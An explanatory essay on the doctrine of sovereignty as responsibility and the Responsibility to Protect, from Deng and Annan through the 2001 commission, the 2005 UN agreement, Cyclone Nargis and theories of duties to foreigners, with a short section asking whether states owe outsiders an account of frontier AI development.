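# Sovereignty as Responsibility and the Control of Globally Dangerous Technologies, Including Frontier AI

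## What does it mean to call sovereignty a responsibility?

Sovereignty as responsibility is the doctrine that a state's authority over its territory includes duties, and that a government that neglects them must answer to outsiders as well as to its own people. Francis Deng, a diplomat and legal anthropologist from what is now South Sudan, developed it with colleagues in the 1990s, when civil wars in Africa and the Balkans were killing and uprooting people whose own governments would not or could not protect them. Deng wanted it to replace an older view of sovereignty. Later writers extended it to duties toward foreigners and to weapons of mass destruction.

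### Sovereignty as control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the usual definition: "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is more than power, since a sovereign claims a right to command and to be obeyed. This authority is supreme because nobody inside the borders outranks the sovereign. It is territorial because people come under it by living in a place, whatever nation they feel they belong to.

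This authority has an internal and an external side. Internally, the state rules and its people may not resist. Externally, foreigners may not interfere with how it rules, much as a no-trespassing law keeps strangers off private land. In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2018) calls the two sides together "sovereignty as control". It goes with a view of international law in which states are bound only by rules they have accepted and, because all states are equals, none may judge another.

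A 1928 arbitration illustrates how little was required of rulers under this view. The United States and the Netherlands both claimed Palmas, a tiny island between the Philippines and Indonesia. The arbitrator, Max Huber, awarded it to the Netherlands because the Dutch had exercised effective control there. Luban points out that nothing in the decision suggests that the island's 750 residents should have a say, or that control might require governing them well.

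The Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, did not prescribe a system of sovereign states. Writers conventionally date this order to those treaties, but a number of scholars now regard that as a myth. Deng's idea also had precedents, since some early theorists believed that a sovereign's power had limits. Jean Bodin, who gave the first systematic account of sovereignty in 1576, held that natural and divine law bound the sovereign, and Hugo Grotius thought that neighbouring princes might discipline a cruel one. The strict version that Deng challenged, in which a state owes outsiders only what it has agreed to, took shape in the nineteenth century, later than its defenders tend to suppose.

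### What the Charter protects

The 1945 Charter of the United Nations put much of the older view into treaty law. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Article 2(4) forbids them to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. This was also a loss of sovereignty, since states had until then kept a right to go to war. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state.

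The bar in Article 2(7) has an important exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Security Council, a body of fifteen states, must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic ties (Article 41), or take military action if it considers those inadequate (Article 42). UN members have agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

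The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council can treat a massacre inside a single country as one if it has the votes. If it lacks them, other states have no clear legal basis for an armed rescue, because the Charter's express exception for states acting without the Council is self-defence against an armed attack.

Meanwhile, governments had been making promises about how they would treat their own people, in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Genocide Convention, both of 1948, and in two binding covenants in the 1960s. By the end of the Cold War, most states had formally accepted duties toward their populations, but outsiders could still do little when a government ignored those duties.

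### Rwanda, Srebrenica, Kosovo

Three episodes in the 1990s made this arrangement hard to defend. The best-known account of them is *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, a panel that Canada set up to find common ground on intervention. In Rwanda in 1994, UN officials and some permanent members of the Council knew that people connected to the government were planning genocide. UN troops were in the country, though too few at the outset, and there were credible strategies for preventing or at least reducing the slaughter, but the Council refused to act. At Srebrenica in Bosnia in 1995, the UN failed to prevent the massacre of thousands of civilians who had sought shelter in an area it had declared safe. Then in 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, went to war to stop abuses by the Belgrade authorities in Kosovo, a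 province of Yugoslavia, but the Council had not authorized the war.

Of the three cases, only Kosovo comes close to showing that sovereignty stood in the way of rescue, though people often cite all three as proof. In Bosnia the UN was already on the ground. In Rwanda the Council had the legal power to act and chose not to use it, and the commission itself called Rwanda a failure of "international will". A new concept of sovereignty might therefore take away an excuse for doing nothing, but it would not on its own make any government willing to send troops.

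### Deng's argument

Deng came to the problem through his work as the UN Secretary-General's representative on internally displaced persons, people who have fled their homes without crossing a border. *In the vacuum of sovereignty* (Deng, 2003) put their number at about 25 million, compared with 12 million refugees. Deng recalled a UN official explaining to an African prime minister that helping "your people" left less money for the refugees in the country. The prime minister replied, "Those are not my people," and added that the food was killing his soldiers. In an interview with the magazine America (2009), Deng described how a government treats the displaced as allies of the enemy and then invokes sovereignty to keep foreign relief away from them.

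Deng's solution was to accept the government's premise that displacement, because it happens inside a country, falls under that country's sovereignty. But he argued that sovereignty, put "positively", entails a responsibility to protect and assist citizens in need, so a government that claims the displaced as its own affair also accepts a duty to look after them. Deng found this a workable basis for talking to governments, probably because it let him begin by agreeing with them. The last step in his argument is more contentious. Responsibility implies accountability, but displaced people can rarely hold their rulers to account. Deng concluded that only the international community had the leverage to make governments do their duty, or could otherwise provide the help itself.

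In *Sovereignty as Responsibility*, Deng, Kimaro and colleagues (1996) had already developed this idea into a framework for African states in conflict. They described sovereignty as "a charge of responsibility" and argued that the state is accountable to constituencies at home and abroad. They judged that South Africa in the 1990s and Ghana since 1980 had made impressive gains, while Rwanda, Somalia, Liberia, Nigeria and Sudan had failed. They intended these standards to guide governments before a crisis as well as to judge them afterwards.

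What should happen to a state that fails is much less clear. Evans (2026), in *The Birth of R2P*, credits Deng and his colleague Roberta Cohen with an important contribution but says their idea did not address outside intervention. Gareth Evans co-chaired the 2001 commission, so he has some reason to stress the gap its report filled. Deng's remark about outsiders filling the vacuum does at least point toward intervention, but it sets no threshold for intervening and names no body to decide.

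Mares (2024), in *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics*, suggests that armed intervention was never the purpose of sovereignty as responsibility. He traces the idea to Deng's writing on Sudan in the early 1970s. British rule through favoured chiefs had done little to prepare the south for a modern state, and when Sudanese officials took over the administration, southerners received four junior posts out of 800. On this reading, Deng mainly wanted capable states that treated all their people as citizens, and he put peace settlements ahead of punishing leaders. Mares argues against critics such as Adom Getachew and Philip Cunliffe, who think the doctrine makes weak states answer to strong ones instead of to their own citizens. He makes a good case about Deng's intentions, but this doesn't settle whether other governments would use the idea as Deng intended.

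### Annan's speech

In his *Economist* essay *Two concepts of sovereignty* (1999), Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called for timely intervention where a state was "unable or unwilling" to stop mass suffering. Two days later, on 20 September, he told the General Assembly that globalization and international cooperation were redefining state sovereignty, and that people now widely understood the state to be "the servant of its people, and not vice versa". Alongside state sovereignty, he described "individual sovereignty", meaning the human rights and freedoms of each person.

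Annan then put a question to each camp. If a coalition had been ready to defend the Tutsi in Rwanda but had not received prompt authorisation from the Council, should it have stood aside? And if states could act without the Council, as in Kosovo, what would stop others from citing the precedent, and who would decide when it applied? He proposed no criteria, but he asked his audience to understand intervention broadly, as including measures from the most peaceful to the most coercive. He also predicted "distrust, scepticism, even hostility".

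At the same meeting, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, president of Algeria and that year's chairman of the Organization of African Unity, called sovereignty "our final defence against the rules of an unjust world," according to the official record of the United Nations (1999). He noted that African states had no active part in the Security Council's decisions. He asked whether interference was valid only in weak states or in all states, and insisted that it required the consent of the state concerned. In the October debate, Brazil's delegate asked when a humanitarian problem became a matter of international concern, according to a United Nations press release (1999).

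Luban is partly right to call the reception "chilly" and to take it as evidence of how novel the idea seemed, but the record is more mixed. Bouteflika did not deny that the UN had a right and a duty to help suffering people. The Philippines, in another press release of the United Nations (1999), upheld state sovereignty but also agreed with Annan that massive violations of human rights called for more innovative approaches. And when the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which first met in November 2000, consulted people around the world, it never heard the claim that a state may do whatever it likes to its own population. Most of the resistance seems to have concerned who would judge and who would enforce. The speech offered little on either question, and Evans reports that Annan later conceded that "individual sovereignty" had only restated the problem.

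### A condition or a duty?

In a footnote, Luban distinguishes two closely related ideas. "Conditional sovereignty" keeps the old concept but gives a state full immunity from interference only as long as it meets certain conditions. "Sovereignty as responsibility" changes the concept itself by making the duties part of what it means to be sovereign. Luban thinks the second is closer to what Deng and Annan had in mind, though he treats the two as one for his own purposes.

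On the conditional view, a state owes outsiders no explanation until they show that it has broken a condition. On the responsibility view, giving an account of itself is part of a state's job, just as a club's treasurer has to show members the books even in years when nothing is missing. The conditional view suits arguments about when force is permissible. The responsibility view is more useful when outsiders want information or assurances from a government that has not yet done anything wrong.

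Deng did not always distinguish a responsibility that comes with sovereignty from a condition for having it. In *Acceptance Statement by Francis M. Deng*, he makes legitimate sovereignty depend on meeting minimum human rights and humanitarian standards, which sounds much like a condition.

As Luban reads them, neither version permits states to attack a country merely because its government is bad. Statehood still depends on the criteria in the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government of whatever quality, and the capacity to deal with other states. A despot who fails the test of responsibility still heads a state, other governments still have to deal with him, and the Charter still protects his country from aggression. But he can no longer answer every criticism by saying that it is nobody else's business, or invoke sovereignty against pressure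 short of force, such as "outcasting", in which other states shut a rule-breaker out of the benefits of cooperation. This makes the doctrine safer than its critics fear, but it also leaves the despot's victims dependent on the Security Council if they need armed help.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. As of December 2026, these systems write software, prove mathematical theorems and act as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available systems, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Chinese developers are some months behind and make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The American and Chinese governments therefore have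 jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, while more than a billion people use AI.

People in other countries have reason to think the risks concern them too. Someone in a third country can use a model built in California or Hangzhou to attack a hospital's computers, or ask it for help with a pathogen, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies have spread. Some researchers also fear that developers could lose control of a very capable system, and the damage would then probably cross borders. Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. But a person in Nairobi or Jakarta who would bear part of the harm has no vote in the United States or China, and no say in how fast the work goes or what safeguards it needs.

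Deng and Annan were thinking of governments that fail the people they govern. With frontier AI, the complaint may come from foreigners about harm that has not happened yet, and the state may be governing its own citizens well. Does a state's duty to answer for its conduct extend to such a technology?

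## What did the 2001 report and the 2005 UN agreement require of states?

In 2001 the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty turned Deng's idea into the responsibility to protect (R2P), a doctrine with thresholds and criteria. In 2005 the world's governments accepted a narrower version at the UN. The commission's text covers some disasters that nobody intends, but governments never agreed to that part.

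### Three meanings of responsibility

The commission argued that a state takes on responsibilities when it signs the UN Charter. In its view, the state keeps all of its sovereignty, but the character of that sovereignty changes from control to responsibility. The commission gave this three meanings. State authorities are responsible for their citizens' lives, safety and welfare. They answer to those citizens and, through the UN, to the international community. And the people who act for the state are accountable for both what they do and what they fail to do.

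The commission also wrote that the change applies to "internal functions and external duties". The external duty it describes (paragraphs 1.35 and 2.8) is to respect the sovereignty of other states by not intervening in their affairs, which sovereignty as control already required. Signing the Charter adds a little more, since members also promise to settle disputes peacefully and to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Nothing in these passages obliges a state to stop a company on its soil from endangering foreigners. On the most natural reading, a government has to explain to the international community only how it treats the people at home.

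### How responsibility passes to outsiders

The primary responsibility lies with the state whose people are in danger. The commission's reasons were partly legal and partly practical. It argued that local authorities are best placed to understand a problem and deal with it, and that citizens have the largest stake in the result. A residual responsibility passes to other states only when the state in question is clearly unwilling or unable to protect its people, or is itself attacking them. A state can be unable without being at fault, so a collapsed state can also meet the test.

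Under paragraph 2.31, residual responsibility also arises where people living outside a state are "directly threatened by actions taking place there", even if the government is neither the one acting nor failing its own population. This is the closest the commission came to addressing danger that crosses borders, and it did not develop the point. In the foreword, the co-chairs explained that they had not designed their framework for states facing attacks on their own nationals, where the Charter's rules on self-defence already gave more explicit authority for force. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, a web page on the doctrine's history, quotes the sentence from 2.31 but stops just before the clause about people living outside the state.

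The responsibility has three parts: to prevent, to react and to rebuild. The commission called prevention the most important, and applied it to "other forms of man-made catastrophe" as well as to war. Outsiders can offer aid, mediation, fact-finding missions and human rights monitors, or threaten sanctions and prosecutions. The commission cited an estimate that seven international interventions in the 1990s had cost about $200 billion, of which better prevention could have saved $130 billion. It also admitted that some governments were refusing even mild help for fear that it would lead to intervention. It replied that outsiders should be frank about which measures are coercive. It also warned that governments which refuse help may bring heavier measures on themselves, which is probably true but won't have reassured governments that already feared intervention.

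If prevention fails, the commission said, outsiders should react with the least coercive measures that might work. It discussed arms embargoes, freezes on leaders' foreign assets, travel bans and suspension from international bodies, and warned that blanket economic sanctions mostly hurt civilians. It said that the barrier for such measures "can be set lower" than for military force, but did not specify how low. Nearly all of its precise rules concern military force, so it gives less guidance to anyone who wants to apply the doctrine by other means.

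The duty to rebuild applies especially after a military intervention. The interveners must help restore security, courts and the economy, and then hand the country back. Until then, its sovereignty is suspended in practice but not in law.

### When force is justified

The commission set six conditions for military intervention:

- Right authority: those who want to intervene must always ask the Security Council first.
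- Just cause: people are suffering serious and irreparable harm, or are about to.
- Right intention: the main purpose is to stop or avert suffering. Overthrowing a regime is not a legitimate aim in itself, though it may be necessary to disable the regime's capacity to harm its people.
- Last resort: there are reasonable grounds for believing that milder measures would not have worked, even if there was no time to try them all.
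- Proportional means: the operation is no larger, longer or more intense than its purpose requires.
- Reasonable prospects: the intervention can probably succeed without doing more harm than inaction, a condition that the commission thought would rule out war against any permanent member of the Council.

Authority was the hardest of these to settle. If the Council refused or stalled, the commission suggested an emergency session of the General Assembly, or action by a regional organisation that would seek the Council's approval afterwards. It asked the permanent members not to use the veto when their vital interests were not at stake. Evans recalls that the American commissioner Lee Hamilton held out until the last hour of the last meeting over whether a coalition could act outside these routes. The compromise warned the Council that if it failed to act, others might, and that the UN's standing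 could suffer, but it did not approve such action.

Just cause requires large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, either of which may be "actual or apprehended". Loss of life can qualify with or without genocidal intent, and whether it results from deliberate state action, neglect, inability to act or the collapse of the state. The commission's examples include mass starvation after a state has collapsed, and "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes" in which many people are dying or may die and the government cannot or will not cope or call for help. The commission put no number on "large scale". It excluded systematic racial discrimination, the jailing of opponents and military coups, which it thought might justify sanctions but not war.

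The commission allowed for apprehended harm so that outsiders would not have to wait for a genocide to begin. But the harm must be "imminently likely", and the commission defended acting in advance only where there was "clear evidence of likely large scale killing". The word "killing" suggests that the commission had massacres in mind, although the general condition refers to loss of life.

The commission expected the parties to give competing accounts of events, and would have liked the evidence to come from a report by an impartial body outside government. The International Committee of the Red Cross was the obvious candidate, but it was unwilling because it has to stay out of political decisions. The remaining options were reports by UN agencies and other credible organisations, or a fact-finding mission sent by the Security Council or the Secretary-General. These methods suit a danger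 that refugees can describe and visitors can see, but they would work less well for a danger that only specialists can assess, particularly if most of the evidence is inside the laboratory creating it.

### What governments agreed to in 2005

The report came out shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when few governments were thinking about humanitarian intervention. A panel set up by Annan revived it in 2004, and in 2005 it went to a UN summit of heads of state and government. By Evans's account, Russia and a small group of developing countries resisted almost to the end, and the most important support came from sub-Saharan African states led by South Africa. The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, had already given the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. This makes it hard to describe R2P as simply a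 Western project, whatever use Western governments later made of it.

The UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) sets out the agreement in two paragraphs. In paragraph 138, each state accepts that it must protect its populations from genocide, ethnic cleansing, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and must prevent these crimes and their incitement. In paragraph 139, the international community accepts a responsibility to help protect populations from these crimes by peaceful means. If those means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect their populations, states are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case.

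Governments therefore kept the commission's basic structure but narrowed its scope. They replaced large-scale loss of life with four crimes, so neglect, state collapse and environmental catastrophe no longer count unless they involve one of those crimes. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk 2015) reports that the negotiators left out natural catastrophes deliberately. Governments also dropped the clause about people outside the state and the commission's criteria for using force. Coercion has to go through the Council, and the agreement contains no call for restraint with the veto and no alternative if the Council is blocked. States declared themselves "prepared" to act case by case, which is well short of a duty to act.

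The two paragraphs are a political commitment, not a treaty, although much of what states committed to was already law under the Genocide Convention and other agreements. Evans regrets the loss of the criteria for force, but rejects the complaint that the summit fell short of the commission's work, because the critical themes survived. His judgement is fair for massacres, but the summit left out most of what the commission had proposed for other kinds of catastrophe.

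### Cyclone Nargis

A disaster in Myanmar tested the new limits less than three years later. In early May 2008 Cyclone Nargis hit the Irrawaddy delta, killing about 140,000 people and severely affecting at least 1.5 million more. The ruling generals were preparing a referendum and feared foreign influence. According to Junk, they refused visas to aid workers, seized two air deliveries from the World Food Programme and deported a search-and-rescue team from Qatar.

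On 7 May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested applying R2P through a Security Council resolution that would authorise aid deliveries and impose them on the government. France's UN ambassador talked of sending men. Few governments supported this, and even the French president did not back it in public. In the end France asked only for a briefing by the UN's humanitarian chief and a formal Council statement calling for access, and it got only the briefing.

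China answered that a natural disaster was not the Council's business, and its representative compared it to the 2003 heatwave, which by some estimates killed 11,000 people in France. Russia and South Africa also saw no threat to international peace. Indonesia, which generally supported R2P, preferred other forums and a regional response. *Update Report No. 4* (2008), from the monitoring group Security Council Report, recorded serious concern among many UN members about an apparent attempt to widen the 2005 agreement. Some governments that wanted more pressure on the generals also read the agreement narrowly. Britain's ambassador said that R2P did not cover natural disasters, although its foreign secretary wanted every UN instrument to remain available.

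France's defenders made two different arguments. Ramesh Thakur, who had served on the 2001 commission, pointed out that its report listed environmental catastrophes. Governments had since dropped them, however. Kouchner and Evans focused instead on the generals' conduct, arguing that a government that knowingly keeps food and medicine from dying people may be committing a crime against humanity, one of the four crimes. Evans thought there was at least a prima facie case that the generals had done so.

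This second argument stays within the 2005 text. Opponents mostly avoided it by talking about the storm, and Junk notes that treating the matter as disaster response helped them. But E-International Relations' *Burma and the responsibility to protect* reports that Evans and Thakur also warned that invoking R2P here could damage a fragile consensus, and that Kouchner later retracted the call as inappropriate where there was no conflict.

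It is unclear whether the threat did any good. Germany's UN ambassador at the time told Junk that the French rhetoric had delayed aid by several weeks. Another scholar, Jürgen Haacke, believes the threat pushed the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to mediate and made the generals more responsive. Both judgements are hard to check because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. The effect on the doctrine's scope is clearer. Junk found that in the UN debates that followed, speakers cited Myanmar as an incorrect use of R2P and nobody defended the French position.

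The refusal was based partly on how governments read the text, but several also worried about Western dominance or about being drawn into an intervention. The Council did not need R2P to act. In 1994 it had treated the size of the humanitarian crisis in Rwanda as a threat to peace in the region. Myanmar therefore helped to settle how far R2P reaches but left the Council's powers under the Charter unchanged.

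### The three pillars

In January 2009 Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, published a UN report, *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, on how the UN would apply the agreement. He wrote that R2P covers only the four crimes "until Member States decide otherwise", and that extending it to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would stretch it "beyond recognition or operational utility".

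Within that scope, Ban arranged the duties as three pillars. Pillar one is each state's responsibility to protect its populations, whether citizens or not, from the four crimes. Pillar two is the commitment of other states to help it do so, for instance by building up its institutions. Pillar three is their responsibility to respond together, in a "timely and decisive" way, when a state is manifestly failing to protect its populations. This response can range from mediation to the use of force, which the Council authorised in Libya in 2011. Ban gave the example of the diplomacy that helped to stop the bloodshed after Kenya's disputed 2007 election. The pillars have no fixed order, so outsiders need not wait for assistance to fail before they respond in other ways.

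Governments debated the plan that summer. Over 50 endorsed the three pillars, and members were united in limiting the doctrine to the four crimes, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect* (2020). Egypt, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, gave one reason for this limit when it raised the concern that states might abuse the doctrine if it applied to anything else, according to a United Nations press release.

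### R2P in 2025 and 2026

The scope has not changed since. Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres called the doctrine an "unfulfilled promise" at its twentieth anniversary in June 2025, though his report drew on a survey that found broad support for it. IPS's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025) reported that many powerful members spoke against the doctrine in the General Assembly a week later.

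Guterres's next report, in June 2026, again dealt with atrocity crimes, mainly how to prevent them. He admitted that the international community has too often failed to protect people at risk, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General’s 2026 Report on R2P* (2026). He also suggested that the General Assembly might take up a case when the Security Council fails to act, one of the alternatives the 2001 commission had named.

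When the Assembly debated that report in July 2026, speakers represented 89 countries, and the overwhelming majority reaffirmed the two paragraphs from 2005. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) also records complaints about double standards, with 20 speakers referring to Gaza and the Occupied Palestinian Territory. The United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* (2026) reports Cuba's objection that there were no clear criteria for who decides when the principle applies. R2P therefore has wide support in principle, but its record in practice is poor.

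Eleven speakers raised concerns that new technologies, including artificial intelligence, help people incite, plan and commit atrocities. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect records no proposal to treat a dangerous technology as grounds for R2P in its own right.

### If a technology threatened many lives

Suppose that the danger came from an engineered pathogen or some other powerful technology. The two texts would lead to quite different results.

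| Situation | 2001 report | 2005 Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A government uses the technology to massacre people at home | Applies, with force as a last resort | Applies, with force only through the Security Council |
| An accident is killing many people at home, and the government cannot or will not cope | Applies, with force as a last resort | Does not apply, unless the government's conduct is one of the four crimes |
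| There is clear evidence that such an accident is imminent | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| The technology directly threatens people abroad | Residual responsibility, but no criteria for using force | Does not apply, unless someone is preparing one of the four crimes |
| Experts disagree about whether a disaster will happen | Prevention only | Does not apply |

The commission did not list technological accidents among its examples, but it meant the examples to be typical, not exhaustive. An accident that kills on a large scale because a government neglected the danger fits its general condition well. The condition is harder to apply before an accident, because if experts are divided, there is no "clear evidence" of imminent harm. That leaves only the duty to prevent man-made catastrophes through advice, assistance and diplomatic pressure.

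Under the 2005 text, a government's knowledge and intent matter a great deal. Crimes against humanity are acts committed knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A government that lets a company take reckless risks is not attacking anyone in that sense. If an accident followed and the government deliberately kept medicine from the victims, Evans's argument about Myanmar would apply, but too late to prevent the accident.

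People abroad get the least protection. Paragraph 138 makes a state responsible for "its populations", which includes foreigners living in the country but not people across the border. A government that protects its own people while a laboratory on its territory endangers everyone else, whether with a virus or with frontier AI, breaches nothing it accepted in paragraphs 138 and 139. The only part of the 2001 report that counts against this is a clause in paragraph 2.31, which the report does not develop. The Security Council could still declare the technology a threat to peace and act under Chapter VII, if it had the votes, but that power comes from the UN Charter, not from R2P.

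## What do governments owe to people outside their borders?

In 2005 governments accepted duties toward the people living on their own territory. Several writers have argued that sovereignty also carries duties toward outsiders, though they disagree about whether a state owes these duties to other governments, to individual foreigners or to humanity as a whole. The answer affects how much the state has to do and who may complain if it does nothing.

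### Duties between governments

Bruce Jones, Carlos Pascual and Stephen Stedman built on Deng's idea in *Power and Responsibility* (2009), a book from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The opening chapter, *Sovereignty's Last Best Chance*, defines "responsible sovereignty" as the principle that a sovereign state has duties to other states as well as to its own citizens. Deng had argued that governments should answer abroad for how they treat people at home, and the book extends this accountability to anything they do that has effects beyond their borders.

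They base this conclusion on a government's duty to its own citizens. A new virus, a smuggled nuclear weapon or a changing climate can harm people in any country, and even the strongest state cannot deal with such threats alone. To protect its people, a government therefore needs agreements with other governments, which will require it to accept limits on its own conduct. The three writers consider this a conservative position, since it aims to preserve a state's freedom to decide how best to protect its citizens. They also think that strict non-interference was once useful because it produced order among very unequal powers and gave weak states some protection from strong ones, but that it does little against dangers that cross borders without an army.

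This reasoning works best when a state faces the same danger as everyone else. If a government expects most of the benefit from an activity and only a small part of the damage, its duty to its own citizens may be a reason to go ahead. Jones, Pascual and Stedman can reply that it will later need other governments' trust on other matters. That is true of most states most of the time, but this reply makes a state's duty to outsiders depend on what it needs from them.

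They insist that states negotiate what these duties require. On nuclear weapons, terrorism, global warming and biological security, they take their standards from treaties and forums that the United States and others have already joined. Where a new problem needs new commitments, they only suggest a direction. This should reassure governments that fear rules written in Washington. It also brings responsible sovereignty close to the older view that a state owes outsiders only what it has agreed to. Under it, though, states still have a duty to answer for their effects abroad and to help work out rules for them, which matters most when a new danger is not yet covered by any treaty.

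Powerful states have a further "responsibility to build", which requires them to help weaker states become able to meet their obligations. A poor country that cannot detect a disease outbreak therefore has a claim to help from richer countries, as well as a duty to them. Jones, Pascual and Stedman set no general penalty for governments that fail to meet their responsibilities. They rely on institutions that review whether governments keep their commitments, and they proposed a new group of sixteen major and rising powers to prepare agreements before taking them to other states.

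Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, distinguished his version from Deng's. Haass (2016) writes in Foreign Affairs that R2P concerns a government's obligations to its own citizens, which other states may supposedly enforce by measures up to military intervention. His "sovereign obligation" concerns what a country owes to other countries. It keeps the older respect for borders and leaves governments generally free to act as they wish at home, within widely accepted law such as the Genocide Convention. Haass wants to add these obligations to the traditional order because events inside one country now rarely affect that country alone.

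A 2017 review of Haass's book from the US National Defense University Press quotes him as describing a realism concerned less with what a country does within its borders than with what it does beyond them. That is slightly misleading, since most of his examples begin inside a country, with an epidemic, a power station or a gang of hackers. He seems to be concerned with where the effects fall.

These obligations are more developed in some fields than in others. Governments are already supposed to detect outbreaks of infectious disease, notify other countries and respond, although many lack the capacity or the will. Haass welcomed the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which each country sets its own target, as a step toward sovereign obligation. He suggested that wealthier governments help others reach their targets and consider penalties for those that miss them. He found little agreement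 on rules for cyberspace and wanted governments to start work on a code of conduct. The code would require each government to refrain from prohibited attacks, do everything in its power to stop others from launching them from its territory, and punish those who did.

That last duty goes well beyond what governments accepted in 2005. A state can meet it only by controlling private people and companies, so it could not excuse itself by pointing out that its own officials had done nothing wrong.

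Haass proposes different responses for different fields. He mentions public criticism of governments that shirk their health duties, arbitration of trade disputes and, in a shorter version called *World Order 2.0* (2017), sanctions or retaliation for misconduct in cyberspace. He allows that terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons may occasionally call for force. He thinks no one can impose the scheme, so governments would have to accept it voluntarily, after years or decades of consultation that would begin among the major powers.

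The United States would have to accept obligations too. Haass thinks the Federal Reserve should regularly consult other central banks and consider their views when it sets interest rates, because the dollar is the world's reserve currency. The underlying principle seems to be that states whose domestic decisions heavily affect others owe them more consultation than ordinary states do, though Haass does not develop it.

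*Defining Down Sovereignty*, a 2016 essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, proposes a smaller change. It would add one international responsibility, to prevent international terrorism, as a shared understanding among states, without trying to turn it into law.

Haass carefully distinguishes his idea from Deng's, but his version is much like the Brookings one. In both, governments owe the duty to other governments. This is realistic, because governments do the negotiating, but a person abroad gets only as much protection as her own government chooses to demand. If it stays silent because it depends on the other state for aid or weapons, she has no claim of her own.

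### Duties to foreigners as persons

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti (2013) compares the older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate, separated from other properties by rivers or deserts. He argues that a state today is more like the owner of a small apartment in a packed high-rise with two hundred families, none of whom can move out. A kitchen fire in one apartment soon affects all of them.

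In *AJIL Symposium*, a summary for the blog Opinio Juris, Benvenisti writes that governments' everyday regulatory decisions shape the prospects of people in faraway countries, who have no meaningful part in those decisions, either directly or through their own governments. He wants to change how states decide rather than hand such decisions to global institutions, because states remain the main policymakers. Under trustee sovereignty, a government holds its power partly in trust for humanity and must take account of everyone its policies may affect.

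Benvenisti's first argument starts from self-determination, the right of a people to run its own affairs. The purpose of that right is to give people control over their own lives. If every people exercises it only within its own borders, decisions made abroad can leave them with little control, so the value that justifies sovereignty also supports giving outsiders some say. Second, he argues that governments must recognise the equal moral worth of all individuals. They may still favour their own citizens, but they must be able to justify this to the people they treat differently. Third, he argues that the earth belongs to everyone, and that a state that keeps part of it for itself owes everyone else an explanation.

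Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, traces the argument about the earth to an image of Cicero's that Grotius took up, in which the world is a theatre and each spectator has a right to a seat for as long as the show lasts. The image fits land, water and the atmosphere naturally, but it helps less with things people have made, such as drugs or machines, because nobody held them in common beforehand.

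The argument from self-determination extends more easily to such things, since it depends only on how much a decision affects other people's lives. But it may apply too widely. A large country's interest rates, farm subsidies and even films affect foreigners, and no government could give all of them a real say.

The duties Benvenisti derives are modest enough to avoid most of this difficulty. A state must consider foreigners' interests when it makes and carries out policy. It must give the people affected a voice in the process and accommodate their interests where it can do so without any loss to itself. It must also be accountable to them to some degree, in practice by giving reasons. These duties apply to parliaments and courts as well as to ministers, whether or not other states observe them. In an earlier version of the article, Benvenisti (2011) says they hold "even absent specific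 treaty obligations". Responsible sovereignty, by comparison, leaves most of the content of states' duties to negotiation.

Suppose a government is about to license a laboratory near its border that will work on dangerous viruses. As a trustee, it would have to ask what an escape could do to people across the border, let them comment, and explain its decision to them. It would also have to share any safety data it had already collected if it lost nothing by doing so. It would not normally have to move the laboratory at great expense. If it listened carefully and then went ahead, it would have met most of its duties.

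Luban notes that the rule that a state should choose the policy that makes outsiders better off if its own people lose nothing by it corresponds to weak Pareto efficiency, a standard from economics. Benvenisti stops at minimal duties because he does not want to burden states until there are safeguards for their right to favour their own citizens and a workable way to share the burden among states.

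Benvenisti does make an exception, which Luban's description of the theory leaves out. His summary on Opinio Juris adds in a parenthesis that states may have "to incur costs in cases of catastrophes". The phrase most obviously fits a state that could send help after an earthquake abroad. It would be strange, though, if a government had to pay for relief after a disaster in another country but not for precautions against causing one. If the exception covers precautions as well, it is the most demanding part of the theory, and much depends on how likely and how large a catastrophe has to be before a state must incur costs to avoid it.

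A state that neglects these duties would face outside monitoring and review, for example by national or international courts. R2P can allow outsiders to intervene in a country by force, whereas Benvenisti wants countries to include outsiders in their decision-making. He expects trusteeship to limit powerful countries most, because their decisions have the widest effects.

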